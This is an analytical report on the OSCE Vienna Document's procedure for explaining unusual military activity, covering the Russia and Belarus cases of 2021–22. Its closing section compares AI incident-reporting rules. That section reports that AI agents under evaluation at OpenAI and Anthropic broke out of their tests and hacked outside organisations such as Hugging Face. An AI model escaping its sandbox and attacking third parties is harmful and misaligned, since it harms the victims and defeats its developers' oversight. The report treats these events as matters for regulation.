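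The United States estimated between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel, up from about 100,000 on 30 January. This is higher than Ukraine's estimate partly because it includes the troops in Belarus, units of the Russian National Guard and other internal security forces, and the Russian-led forces already fighting in eastern Ukraine. Ukraine did not mention the last two groups, so the estimates don't contradict each other. Davis's figure of roughly 190,000 troops for mid-February is the top of the American range. Canada cited satellite images that pointed to more than 150,000 troops along the border, with further battalion groups arriving.

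Russia could have corrected any of these numbers at the meeting but did not, so they went into the record as the only detailed figures the participating States had.

Several delegations attached recommendations to the journal, and most of these overlapped:

- **Information.** Russia should answer the questions in Ukraine's request and in the chair's report. The European Union asked for the total number of troops, their units and major weapons, and the exact date of their return.
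- **Access.** Russia should invite other states to visit the areas of concern under paragraph 18 and admit inspectors again. The United States suggested adding a helicopter flight over the area.
- **Briefings.** Russia should report regularly to the Forum for Security Co-operation on its activities near the border. Latvia based a similar proposal on an OSCE catalogue of stabilising measures for local crises.
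- **Withdrawal.** Russia should pull back the additional troops. Ukraine wanted this done at once, including in Crimea.

The European Union also addressed the other governments, recommending that they make use of their rights to inspect and to verify reported data.

Ukraine's delegation did not expect these recommendations to work. It reminded the meeting that delegations had made proposals in April 2021 and that Russia had responded by sending more troops. It asked the others not to stop at a compilation of advice that Russia "most likely would ignore anyway", and to agree on concrete measures in Brussels and other capitals that would get Russia to back down. Germany and France wanted the chair to write a report as a basis for more consultations.

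The journal records no decision and no joint recommendation by the Permanent Council and the Forum, so the advice represented only the governments that had offered it. In TASS's *OSCE meeting on situation at Russian-Ukrainian border yields no resolutions*, Gavrilov confirmed that the meeting had produced no resolutions, an outcome Russia's objection had guaranteed.

Seven days had passed since the request. The Permanent Council had set its next regular meeting for 3 March. On 24 February Russian forces attacked Ukraine from the north, east and south.

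### The Baltic states' request to Belarus

Belarus received its request two days before Russia did and handled it differently. It replied on 11 February according to the European Union, or on 12 February by its own account. The 48-hour deadline ended on the 11th, so a reply on the 12th would have been late, but the Baltic delegations complained to the joint meeting about the reply's content, not its timing.

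At the consultation meeting on 14 February, which 36 states attended, Belarus disputed the request much as Russia was disputing Ukraine's. In the Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022), the delegation said that its presence did not mean it accepted the use of the procedure. It said that the exercise was below the thresholds for notice, and that Belarus had already done more than it had to by making two statements to the Forum, briefing military attachés, accrediting more than 150 media representatives, and inviting Lithuania and Latvia to send observers.

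Russia could have attended without weakening its legal position. Belarus made the same objection at the meeting, and no delegation claimed that Belarus had conceded anything by attending.

Belarus also complained that its partners had settled on the next step regardless of its answer, and that it had read their reactions in the press, along with quotations from its own reply. The complaint has some merit. Ukraine had announced its next step on the day it sent its request, and Nikolenko described the parallel meetings on Russia and Belarus as part of Ukraine's "diplomatic deterrence strategy". Latvia told the joint meeting that the process was really about foreign troops on Ukraine's border. But a request can serve a political purpose and still contain proper questions, and Belarus could have weakened the campaign against it by answering them.

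Belarus did not say how large the force was or when the Russians would leave. The United States estimated that roughly 30,000 Russian troops were in Belarus. Lithuania recalled that a Belarusian general had said in January that almost all of the country's armed forces would take part in the exercise. Belarus's claim to be below a threshold of 9,000 troops was therefore barely credible, unless it had divided the exercise into several.

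The one new fact in Belarus's reply was that some Russian units from the Eastern Military District, which covers Russia's Far East, were carrying out tasks outside the exercise. Belarus described these tasks as measures to defend the border, including the border with Ukraine. The Baltic states and the United States could then ask who commanded these units, what they were reinforcing and why they were needed at that time. The United States suspected that the exercise and the border measures formed a single activity, in which case the troops in both would count towards the threshold.

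Belarus may not have been free to answer every question. Lithuania had written to Belarus as the host, but most of the troops causing concern were Russian. Latvia found it "extremely hard to believe" that a state did not know how many foreign soldiers were on its territory or when they would leave. It seems more likely that Belarus knew at least the numbers but could not publish them without Moscow's consent. Lithuania had expected Russia to attend as co-organiser of the exercise, but Russia also stayed away from both meetings on Belarus.

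The joint meeting on Belarus ran from 3.05 to 4.35 p.m. on 16 February, according to the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting* (2022). The delegations made much the same recommendations as they would to Russia two days later. Lithuania added that the states should discuss how to improve the procedure. Lithuania also welcomed the invitation to observe the last days of the exercise, from 18 to 20 February, but argued that voluntary gestures could not replace agreed measures. Belarus accused the Baltic states of politicising the matter and said the exercise threatened nobody. Latvia replied that asking for an explanation was not politicisation. This meeting also ended without a decision.

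Outside the procedure, the Ukrainian and Belarusian defence ministers spoke by telephone on 14 February, and Davis reports that their countries agreed to observe each other's exercises. The timing suggests that the pressure in Vienna may have helped, though the ministries had been in contact for some days and might have agreed anyway. Ukraine called the contacts a positive sign but told the joint meeting that it still did not know when the Russian troops would begin to leave Belarus, how long this would take or what schedule they would follow.

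### What each request obtained

| | Ukraine's request to Russia | Baltic states' request to Belarus |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 11 February | 9 February |
| Reply | Denial a few hours late, repeated on 14 February | Partial answer on 11 or 12 February |
| Consultation meeting | 15 February, 44 states, Russia absent | 14 February, 36 states, Belarus present |
| Joint meeting | 18 February, Russia absent | 16 February, Belarus present |
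| Number of troops | Not given | Not given |
| Date of return | Not given | Not given |
| Purpose | "Planned combat training", according to Gavrilov | Exercise, plus separate border measures |
| Offer to observe | None | Invitations to Lithuania and Latvia |
| Joint decision | None | None |

The Baltic states' request led to a hearing, an invitation and one useful disclosure, while Ukraine's led only to a denial. Several delegations thanked Belarus for engaging and contrasted it with Russia. Neither request established how many troops there were or when they would return, which mattered most to a government trying to judge whether an attack was coming. Union Resolve was due to end on 20 February, and Russian troops crossed into Ukraine from Belarus on 24 February.

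## Checking a reply and interpreting a refusal

Russia described its deployments of February 2022 as planned training, and Belarus said Union Resolve was below the thresholds for notice. Paragraph 16 gives other states no way to check whether such statements are true. A government that doubts a reply can ask for an inspection under Chapter IX of the Vienna Document, hope for an invitation under paragraph 18, or rely on satellites and other intelligence.

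### Inspections under Chapter IX

A participating State can inspect an area in another participating State if it believes an activity large enough to require notice is taking place there. Under the 1999 text, whose main terms on inspection still apply, it must ask between 36 hours and five days before its team arrives, and the other government has 24 hours to reply. Up to four inspectors then have 48 hours in the area, with escorts, and may survey it from the ground and the air. The inspecting state sends a report to all other participating States within 14 days. In March 2014, Ukraine sent four inspectors to Russia's Belgorod and Kursk regions, where they had about 13,000 square kilometres to cover by car and helicopter, according to TASS.

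Inspections have quotas, but requests for an explanation do not. A state need not accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. Russia has the largest territory in the zone but the same quota as Luxembourg. Inspections by allies count too, so Belarus could use up one of Russia's three without seeking any information. Ukraine welcomed verification in 2014 and accepted far more than it had to. By the end of October, Shakirov reports, 27 states had carried out 19 verification activities there, while 11 states had carried out five in Russia.

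The host may refuse an inspection request that is within the quota only because of force majeure, a term the states left undefined. It may close sensitive sites to the inspectors, but it should keep these few and small and may not use them to hide an activity that requires notice.

Inspectors check whether military activity reaches the thresholds for notice. Sergei Ryzhkov, who headed the Russian centre that handles such visits, told TASS that they determine the scope of any activity requiring notice or confirm that there is none. In the example of the two brigades, the inspectors could count 200 tanks and correctly report that nothing in the area required notice, and the neighbour would still not know why the tanks were there. The inspectors would learn a good deal, though, such as which units had come and whether the reply had named the right ones.

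The neighbour can request an inspection before the reply arrives. If it sends both requests at noon on Tuesday, its team can cross the border at midnight on Wednesday, twelve hours before the reply is due, and compare the reply with the brigades it sees. If it waits to read the reply on Thursday, the team cannot enter before midnight on Friday and will still be in the field when the consultation meeting opens on Saturday.

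### The Swiss inspection of May 2021

Russia admitted Swiss inspectors from 19 to 21 May 2021, about six weeks after it told Ukraine that it was not conducting any unusual activity. The Swiss had chosen about 15,000 square kilometres in the Voronezh and Belgorod regions, less than a fifth of their combined area. According to TASS, the commanders of the units stationed there were to brief the inspectors on the units' structure, tasks and activities.

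The area was a sensible choice. The German foreign policy institute SWP (2021) estimated that Russia had moved seven or eight combat battalions, a missile brigade and an artillery brigade to training grounds near Voronezh from the military district that runs from the Urals into central Siberia. A large part of these forces were at the Pogonovo range, about 200 kilometres from the Ukrainian border. Shoigu had said that the troops should be home by 1 May, so if the Swiss area included the range, the Swiss could at least check that promise. Ukraine, which had counted more than 105,000 Russian troops on 22 April, told the OSCE that Russia's account of the withdrawal was only partly true.

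The public cannot tell whether the Swiss found the same. Davis notes that nobody disclosed the outcome and that only participating States may read the report. Confidentiality probably makes a host more willing to let inspectors in, and the governments that most needed the findings did receive them. But it also meant that the findings could not calm anyone outside those governments if they cleared Russia, or embarrass Russia in public if they contradicted it.

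That spring Russia would not explain the troops to Ukraine, yet a few weeks later it let foreign officers into a region where many of those troops had been. One explanation is that there was less to see by 19 May. Another is that Russia objected more to being called on to explain itself than to hosting foreign officers, which fits its behaviour in 2014.

### Invitations, satellites and intelligence

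The host of a paragraph 18 visit chooses how many visitors to admit, but it should include the worried states and take some account of where they want to go. These visits do not count against the inspection quota. A government with nothing to hide could show foreign officers its brigades within a day or two, which would probably reassure a neighbour more than any written reply.

The weakness is that the host also controls the dates and the route. According to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Arms control experts of Belarusian Defence Ministry pay visit to Latvia* (2022), Latvia asked on 2 February 2022 for an inspection under a separate agreement between the two countries. Belarus refused because of Covid-19, then invited Latvian inspectors to watch the last three days of Union Resolve. Belarus was evidently willing to host inspectors despite Covid-19 when it chose the dates.

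States can use satellites without anyone's permission. The states have recognised since Stockholm that "national technical means", which include satellites and other technical intelligence, can help to check compliance. Satellite images are good for checking numbers, locations and dates of return. When Russia announced in mid-February 2022 that some units were going home, other governments could check whether the total was falling, and the United States reported that it had risen.

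Images are poor evidence of purpose, because a tank battalion on an exercise can look much the same from above as one waiting for orders to attack. Intercepted messages or a well-placed agent can reveal the orders. But governments rarely show such material to 56 others, and after the mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, some were reluctant to take it on trust.

| Means of checking | Who decides whether it happens | Good at testing | Main weakness |
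|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection (Chapter IX) | Inspecting state, within the quota | Units, numbers, whether notice was due | 48 hours, one area, three a year |
| Visit (paragraph 18) | Host | Whatever the host shows | Host controls dates and route |
| Satellite images | Any state that has them | Numbers, locations, dates of return | Little evidence of purpose |
| Other intelligence | Any state that has it | Orders and intentions | Hard to share or prove |

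### Russia's refusal of Latvia in January 2022

Latvian inspectors were due in Russia's Bryansk and Smolensk regions from 24 to 29 January 2022 to find out which units were there, what they were doing and whether Russia should have given notice of it. Russia declined the inspection on 21 January because of Covid-19, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Russia’s Defence Ministry declines Latvian OSCE inspection and publishes false statements* (2022). The Russian Defence Ministry nevertheless announced on its website that four Latvian inspectors had arrived on the 24th. That may have been a lie, but it may equally have been a notice that somebody prepared in advance and forgot to cancel.

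Russia's pandemic excuse had some basis, since the Omicron variant was spreading fast that month. Verification under the treaty on conventional forces had also stopped because of Covid-19, and Turkey said in May 2021 that it was admitting some inspectors only as an exception, according to the OSCE's *977. Plenarsitzung des Forums* (2021). Latvia replied that Covid-19 had not stopped Russia from holding large manoeuvres. Russia had also been sending inspectors abroad, including to Latvia in November and December. Garland (2021) reported in the American military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that a Russian team toured U.S. Army training areas in Bavaria shortly before Christmas. The pandemic does not adequately explain why Russia could send inspectors abroad in December but not receive any in January.

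Latvia raised the matter at the Forum for Security Co-operation on 26 January. At the same session Russia volunteered a fairly long account of its deployment to Belarus. The account, which is in the OSCE's *998e séance plénière du Forum* (2022), listed twelve Su-35 fighters, two battalions of S-400 air defence missiles, the training grounds and the airfields, but said only that the number of troops did not exceed the threshold. So Russia was willing to supply facts it had chosen itself, but not to let others check them.

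Russia suspended its implementation of the document in general that January, citing the pandemic, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). It was not singling Latvia out, so the refusal is weaker evidence that Russia was hiding something in Bryansk or Smolensk. But a general suspension is hardly more comforting than a refusal aimed at Latvia alone, because a government preparing an attack would want all inspectors out.

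### What a refusal is worth as evidence

Latvia's defence minister, Artis Pabriks, said that the refusal raised "strong suspicions" that Russia wanted to hide something. How strong they should have been depends on how often governments refuse when they are not planning anything. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact:

chance of attack after a refusal = (chance of attack × refusal rate of attackers) ÷ (overall chance of a refusal)

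The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its neighbour will attack. It also thinks that a state planning an attack would refuse to explain its military activity 80% of the time, and that a state not planning one would refuse 40% of the time. Out of 1,000 such crises, 300 would end in attack, and the attacker would have refused in 240 of them. The other 700 would end without an attack, but 280 of them would also involve a refusal. An attack would therefore follow 240 of the 520 refusals, so a refusal should raise the government's estimate of the chance of attack from 30% to about 46%.

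Now suppose that harmless states refuse 70% of the time. The 700 harmless crises then produce 490 of the 730 refusals, and the other 240, about 33%, come from crises that are not harmless. The government therefore learns little from a refusal.

| Refusal rate of states not planning an attack | Chance of attack after a refusal | Chance of attack after an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77% | 9% |
| 40% | 46% | 13% |
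| 70% | 33% | 22% |

In every row, attackers refuse 80% of the time and the starting chance of an attack is 30%. An answer is reassuring when harmless states nearly always answer, even though one attacker in five answers with a lie. It is much less reassuring when harmless states often refuse.

Russia's conduct in April 2021 moved other governments to a lower row of this table. Russia refused to explain a very large deployment, stayed away from the consultation meeting, and then did not invade. This showed that Russia might refuse even when it was not about to attack, so the same refusal in February 2022 was weaker evidence of an attack than it would otherwise have been.

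How much weaker a refusal becomes as evidence depends on how firmly a government held its first estimate. If the 40% was little better than a guess and counts as only one observed case, one harmless refusal raises it to (0.4 + 1) ÷ 2, or 70%, and a new refusal then gives the 33% chance of attack above. If the estimate counts as five cases, the same harmless refusal raises it only to (2 + 1) ÷ 6, or 50%, and a new refusal still raises the chance of attack to about 41%. One episode shouldn't overturn a well-founded estimate, but Russia had received too few requests in thirty years for anyone to have such an estimate.

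There is a reasonable case against counting April 2021 as harmless. Russia left significant forces near the border, began building up again in November and invaded in February 2022. If the spring deployment was the first stage of the same plan, the 2021 refusal belongs with those of states that went on to attack, and other governments should have been more alarmed the next time. No outside government could have known in early 2022 whether the deployment was part of that plan.

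The two meetings that Russia missed in February 2022 added very little evidence of a planned attack, because Russia had already written on 14 February that it would attend neither. After that decision, it was going to be absent on the 15th and the 18th whether or not it meant to attack. If each absence had been new evidence as strong as the first refusal, the three together would have raised the chance of attack from 30% to 77% on the more alarming set of figures.

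Refusing an inspection used to be a stronger warning sign than refusing an explanation, because states routinely accepted inspections. The encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document* gives an average of 90 inspections a year between 1992 and 2012. The pandemic made refusals more common, and some governments refused for other reasons. Armenia barred Turkish inspectors beginning in July 2020, citing its security, but nobody took this as a sign that it was about to attack Turkey.

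### Verdicts on the procedure

Davis concludes that the Vienna Document "made it possible to draw critical attention to Russia's military build-up" but not to reverse it or prevent the attack. He thinks arms control of this kind can at best give early warning. He is plainly right about prevention, but he seems to give the document a little too much credit for drawing attention, since American officials had been warning of an invasion for months and newspapers had published satellite images of the troops before Ukraine sent its request. The procedure did show governments that doubted the American warnings a list of specific questions that Russia had left unanswered, but it is hard to show that any of them changed its mind as a result.

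Russia says other states abused the procedure. In May 2021 its delegation told the Forum that some of them had used the document's tools, on a baseless pretext, to support one state and put pressure on another. It said the troops had been holding the planned exercises that end each season's training. Shoigu had called the same movements a snap check. Russia could have given Ukraine either explanation in a two-line reply.

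The Belarusian Foreign Ministry claimed more broadly in 2022 that past attempts to use the procedure had brought no benefit and had led to "further escalation". The ministry seems to have confused sequence with cause. Governments send these requests when relations are already bad, so escalation will often follow whether or not the request contributes to it. Russia and Belarus have a better point about motive, because Ukraine did use its request as part of a diplomatic campaign, though full answers would have weakened that campaign.

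In a statement to the OSCE in April 2021, the United States took a more pessimistic view, that such measures work only when states "value transparency" and want to build confidence. Engvall, whom Shakirov quotes, reached a similar conclusion from Georgia and Ukraine, calling the document a tool "built on trust rather than suspicion or control". If so, it fails where failure does the most harm, which is largely correct for a government that has decided on war. But governments that want to avoid war can also blunder into one, and the Cold War drafters worried at least as much about them. Hungary's exchange with Yugoslavia in 1991 comes closest to a success with such governments, and even there the flights continued.

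Schmidt points out in *Der Beitrag konventioneller Rüstungskontrolle zum Krisenmanagement* that agreements like the Vienna Document are also limited to conflicts between states, while most of the new violent conflicts in Europe begin within a single state. A request for an explanation requires a government that commands the forces in question and admits it. Russia at first did not admit to commanding the forces in Crimea in 2014.

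### Proposals and why they stalled

One way to strengthen paragraph 16 would be to let the OSCE send its own fact-finding team when a reply does not satisfy the requesting State. A neutral team would be harder to dismiss as partisan than four officers from a hostile neighbour, and its visit need not count towards the quota of three. The OSCE already has a similar procedure for human rights, the Moscow Mechanism, which lets a group of states send experts to report on a country without its consent. Forty-five states invoked it over Ukraine in March 2022.

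The main question is whether the host could refuse a fact-finding team. A government planning an attack would keep the team out under any rules, so a team would not have stopped Russia. Such teams could make refusals more informative, though. If harmless states got used to admitting them and refused only 10% of the time, a refusal would raise the invented 30% to 77%, as in the first row of the table. This would require governments with nothing to hide to admit teams at short notice, year after year, which several of them would dislike.

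Lower thresholds for notice would also help, but less. If the limit were 7,000 troops, the government in the earlier example would have had to announce its two brigades, and its neighbour might never have needed to ask. More notices would also give everyone a better idea of what is usual. But unless the states closed the other gaps too, the exception for snap exercises would remain, and governments might still be tempted to split a large exercise into several small ones.

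The states have adopted neither idea, because they can change the Vienna Document only by consensus. In 2019, Germany and 33 co-sponsors, including all the NATO members, Sweden, Finland, Georgia and Ukraine, submitted the most recent package of reforms. The German Federal Foreign Office says that Russia categorically rejected it.

Russia set out its reasons at the Forum in May 2021. It regarded the existing document as generally adequate for providing the necessary information, and it refused to discuss a thorough revision separately from the collapsed treaty on conventional forces. It also wanted NATO to freeze its forces on the eastern flank and send the rotating units home. Western governments wanted greater transparency about Russian exercises without reopening the rest, and each side wanted the other to make concessions first.

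Other states were sometimes responsible for the deadlock. Shakirov quotes Pierre von Arx, who recalls that after Russia suspended the treaty on conventional forces in 2007, some other states refused to negotiate on the Vienna Document while Russia was putting forward proposals. Shakirov's list of what Russia might ask for in 2019 included information on rotating forces, visits to naval bases and inspections of American missile defence sites in Europe. By then neither side trusted the other enough to try trading some of these for lower thresholds, though such a trade does not seem absurd in principle.

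### The document in 2026

In December 2025, the German Federal Foreign Office still described the Vienna Document as applicable and politically binding for all 57 states, but said that Russia had turned its January 2022 suspension into a permanent retreat that March. Armenia and Azerbaijan apply it only in part. Other states have kept to the routine better than one might expect. Mamul.am reports that 50 states had supplied their yearly data by February 2023, four of them late, including Ukraine.

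Russia has also been ending its side agreements. In June 2023 it left a 2000 agreement with Finland that gave each country extra inspections, according to TASS's *Finland says notified by Russia about termination of agreement on military inspections*. Belarus has been cooperating more, at least with a friendly partner. Serbian officers inspected a Belarusian airborne brigade in June 2024, the first such event in Belarus for four years, and Belarusian officers have since inspected an area in Serbia, according to Pozirk's *Belarusian military officers inspecting a site in Serbia*.

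A worried state could still send Russia a request under paragraph 16 today. It would learn almost nothing from silence, because a government that ignores the whole document will refuse whether or not it plans an attack. By Bayes' rule, a 30% estimate of an attack would stay at 30%. A refusal from a state that has kept up its inspections would be much more alarming.

Switzerland chairs the OSCE this year and has been trying to bring Russia back into talks. In February its foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, and the OSCE Secretary General, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, talked with Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov in Moscow for about four hours. The Moscow Times' *OSCE Heads Pay First Visit to Moscow Since Ukraine Invasion* (2026) describes it as the first such visit since 2022. In June the OSCE (2026) announced its Annual Security Review Conference, a regular meeting on security in the region. The foreign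 ministers are due to meet in Lugano in December, and RBC-Ukraine's *Switzerland guarantees Lavrov unhindered entry to OSCE* reports that Cassis has promised to let Lavrov in if he chooses to come. Any decision there to reopen the Vienna Document would need Russia's agreement.

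## Deadlines and channels for explaining AI incidents today

As of late 2026, no arrangement for AI incidents entitles one state to an answer from another by a fixed time. The rules with deadlines apply to companies, which must report to a regulator or answer its questions. The two arrangements between governments, the OSCE's cyber security measures and a channel that the United States and China announced in September, have no deadlines.

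The company rules had their first serious test that summer, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside organisations during evaluations at the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Reporting duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, contains two reporting duties. Under Article 73, companies that sell "high-risk" systems in the EU, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls part of a medical device, must report serious incidents. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident, which includes a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or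 the environment. The firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

The report is due as soon as the company establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page shortens the limit to ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states). The company may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which paragraph 16 of the Vienna Document doesn't mention. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause without first telling the authorities.

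The report goes to the authorities of the member state where the incident happened. A German company would therefore report a death in Lisbon to the Portuguese authority, which would have seven days to act and would have to inform the European Commission, the EU's executive, immediately. This is the closest AI law comes to a cross-border explanation, but the explanation comes from a company and the rule applies only inside the EU. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

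Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet, because a company can hardly report on a high-risk system before the rules on such systems apply to it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new starting dates for those rules as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Article 55 matters more for the incidents of 2026. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report the incident and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The article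 sets no number of days. The Commission has published a form for these reports and said that submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The code of practice

The missing numbers are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025. A company that signs its chapter on safety and security agrees to send a first report within these limits, counted from when it learns that its model was involved:

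- **Two days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a model copying itself out.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights.

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The reports should cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause. Paragraph 16 requires far less detail from a government.

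Signing is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign has to comply "another way", as Mätzler puts it in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and would presumably have to argue about what "undue delay" means. The five-day limit suits an escaped AI agent best, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Commission officials told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no report on another episode. Independent security researchers say that OpenAI's agents targeted the software registry RubyGems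 in May and tried to exploit a vulnerability. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claims.

Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which is plausible, but OpenAI may also have sincerely thought nothing serious had happened. Either way, the AI Office learned of the episode only because outsiders found it, since the reporting duty takes effect only when the company decides that an incident qualifies. Under paragraph 16 of the Vienna Document, the worried state decides whether an activity calls for an explanation. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

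### The Commission's requests for information

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission may also require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information that show whether the developer is complying. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted and a deadline. The Commission sets the deadline for each request because there is no standard period like the 48 hours of the Vienna Document. It may also begin with an informal dialogue.

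The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 and used it within the month. Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on the 26th. One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered safety and security, while the other covered copyright and training data. According to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), the Commission said it had written to more than thirty companies but did not name them.

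*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests for information. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

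It is less clear than it should be whether a company must answer. According to Mätzler, the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that for some AI systems a company may ignore a simple request, and risks a fine only if its reply is incorrect or misleading. For general-purpose models, however, it describes the requests as legally binding, with fines under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for ignoring one. *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, on the German site Hardwareluxx, notes that nobody has made public which form the letters to the two companies took. On balance, a developer that ignored an Article 91 request would be taking a serious risk, whatever the letter's title.

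If a reply is inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code (the European Commission's *Article 92*). The detailed rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. After an evaluation, the Commission can order corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Paragraph 16 of the Vienna Document provides for meetings after an inadequate reply, but gives no power to inspect or punish.

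Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to the summer's incidents because it exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. According to Euronews, a Commission official answered that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test and the effects reach the EU market. The official's reading seems sensible, since an intrusion into a real company's systems is no longer only a test, but the lawyers have a fair case based on the exemption's wording. Russia made a similar objection in 2022 when it denied that the Vienna Document procedure applied to its troops, and no one had the authority to overrule it. By contrast, the Commission can fine a company that refuses to explain, and the EU's Court of Justice can decide whether the fine was justified.

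Hardwareluxx dates the start of the OpenAI test that led to the attack to 9 July. If OpenAI's letter went out with the others on 24 August, the formal questions did not come until 46 days after the test began. During those weeks, the AI Office had to rely on what the companies chose to tell it in their briefings.

### California and New York

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made incident reports compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California followed that September with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer of a frontier model, defined by the amount of computing used to train it, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent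 risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also send reports. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

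The law's definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurts nobody would qualify only on other grounds, for example if the model had deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack may well fall outside the law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues from that attack that information-sharing requirements need to improve. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not reveal until 21 July that its agents were responsible.

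New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. A developer that investigates slowly could therefore delay the deadline. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

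### The OSCE's measures on cyber security

The states that adopted the Vienna Document have also agreed on confidence-building measures for computer networks. The OSCE's Permanent Council adopted eleven in December 2013 and added five in March 2016. The measures don't mention AI, but they would apply to a break-in by an AI agent because it is a cyber incident.

Under the third measure, states hold consultations "on a voluntary basis" to reduce the risk that misperception leads to tension or conflict. Under the eighth, each state names a contact point for cyber matters and updates the details every year. A worried government knows which office to contact in another state, and may contact it about anything. The other government may answer fully, say it's looking into the matter, or not reply. The measures set no deadline, don't specify what an answer must contain, and don't provide for a meeting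 if the answer is poor.

The wording on cyber incidents is weaker than the 48-hour deadline for explaining troop movements that many of the same governments had accepted in 1990. Part of the reason may be that states use hacking for espionage every day and would not want to explain it. It is also often harder to tell who is behind an intrusion than who owns a tank near the border. China, whose companies build some of the most capable AI models, is not a participating State.

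### The US–China channel

The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in a fact sheet on 25 September 2026, the day President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China ended a summit in Washington. SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese State Council confirmed the channel the next day in almost identical words, but wrote "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The governments also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

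The public has only about one sentence on how the channel will work. The Greek magazine InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had given no starting date and had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had not produced a formal AI agreement. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

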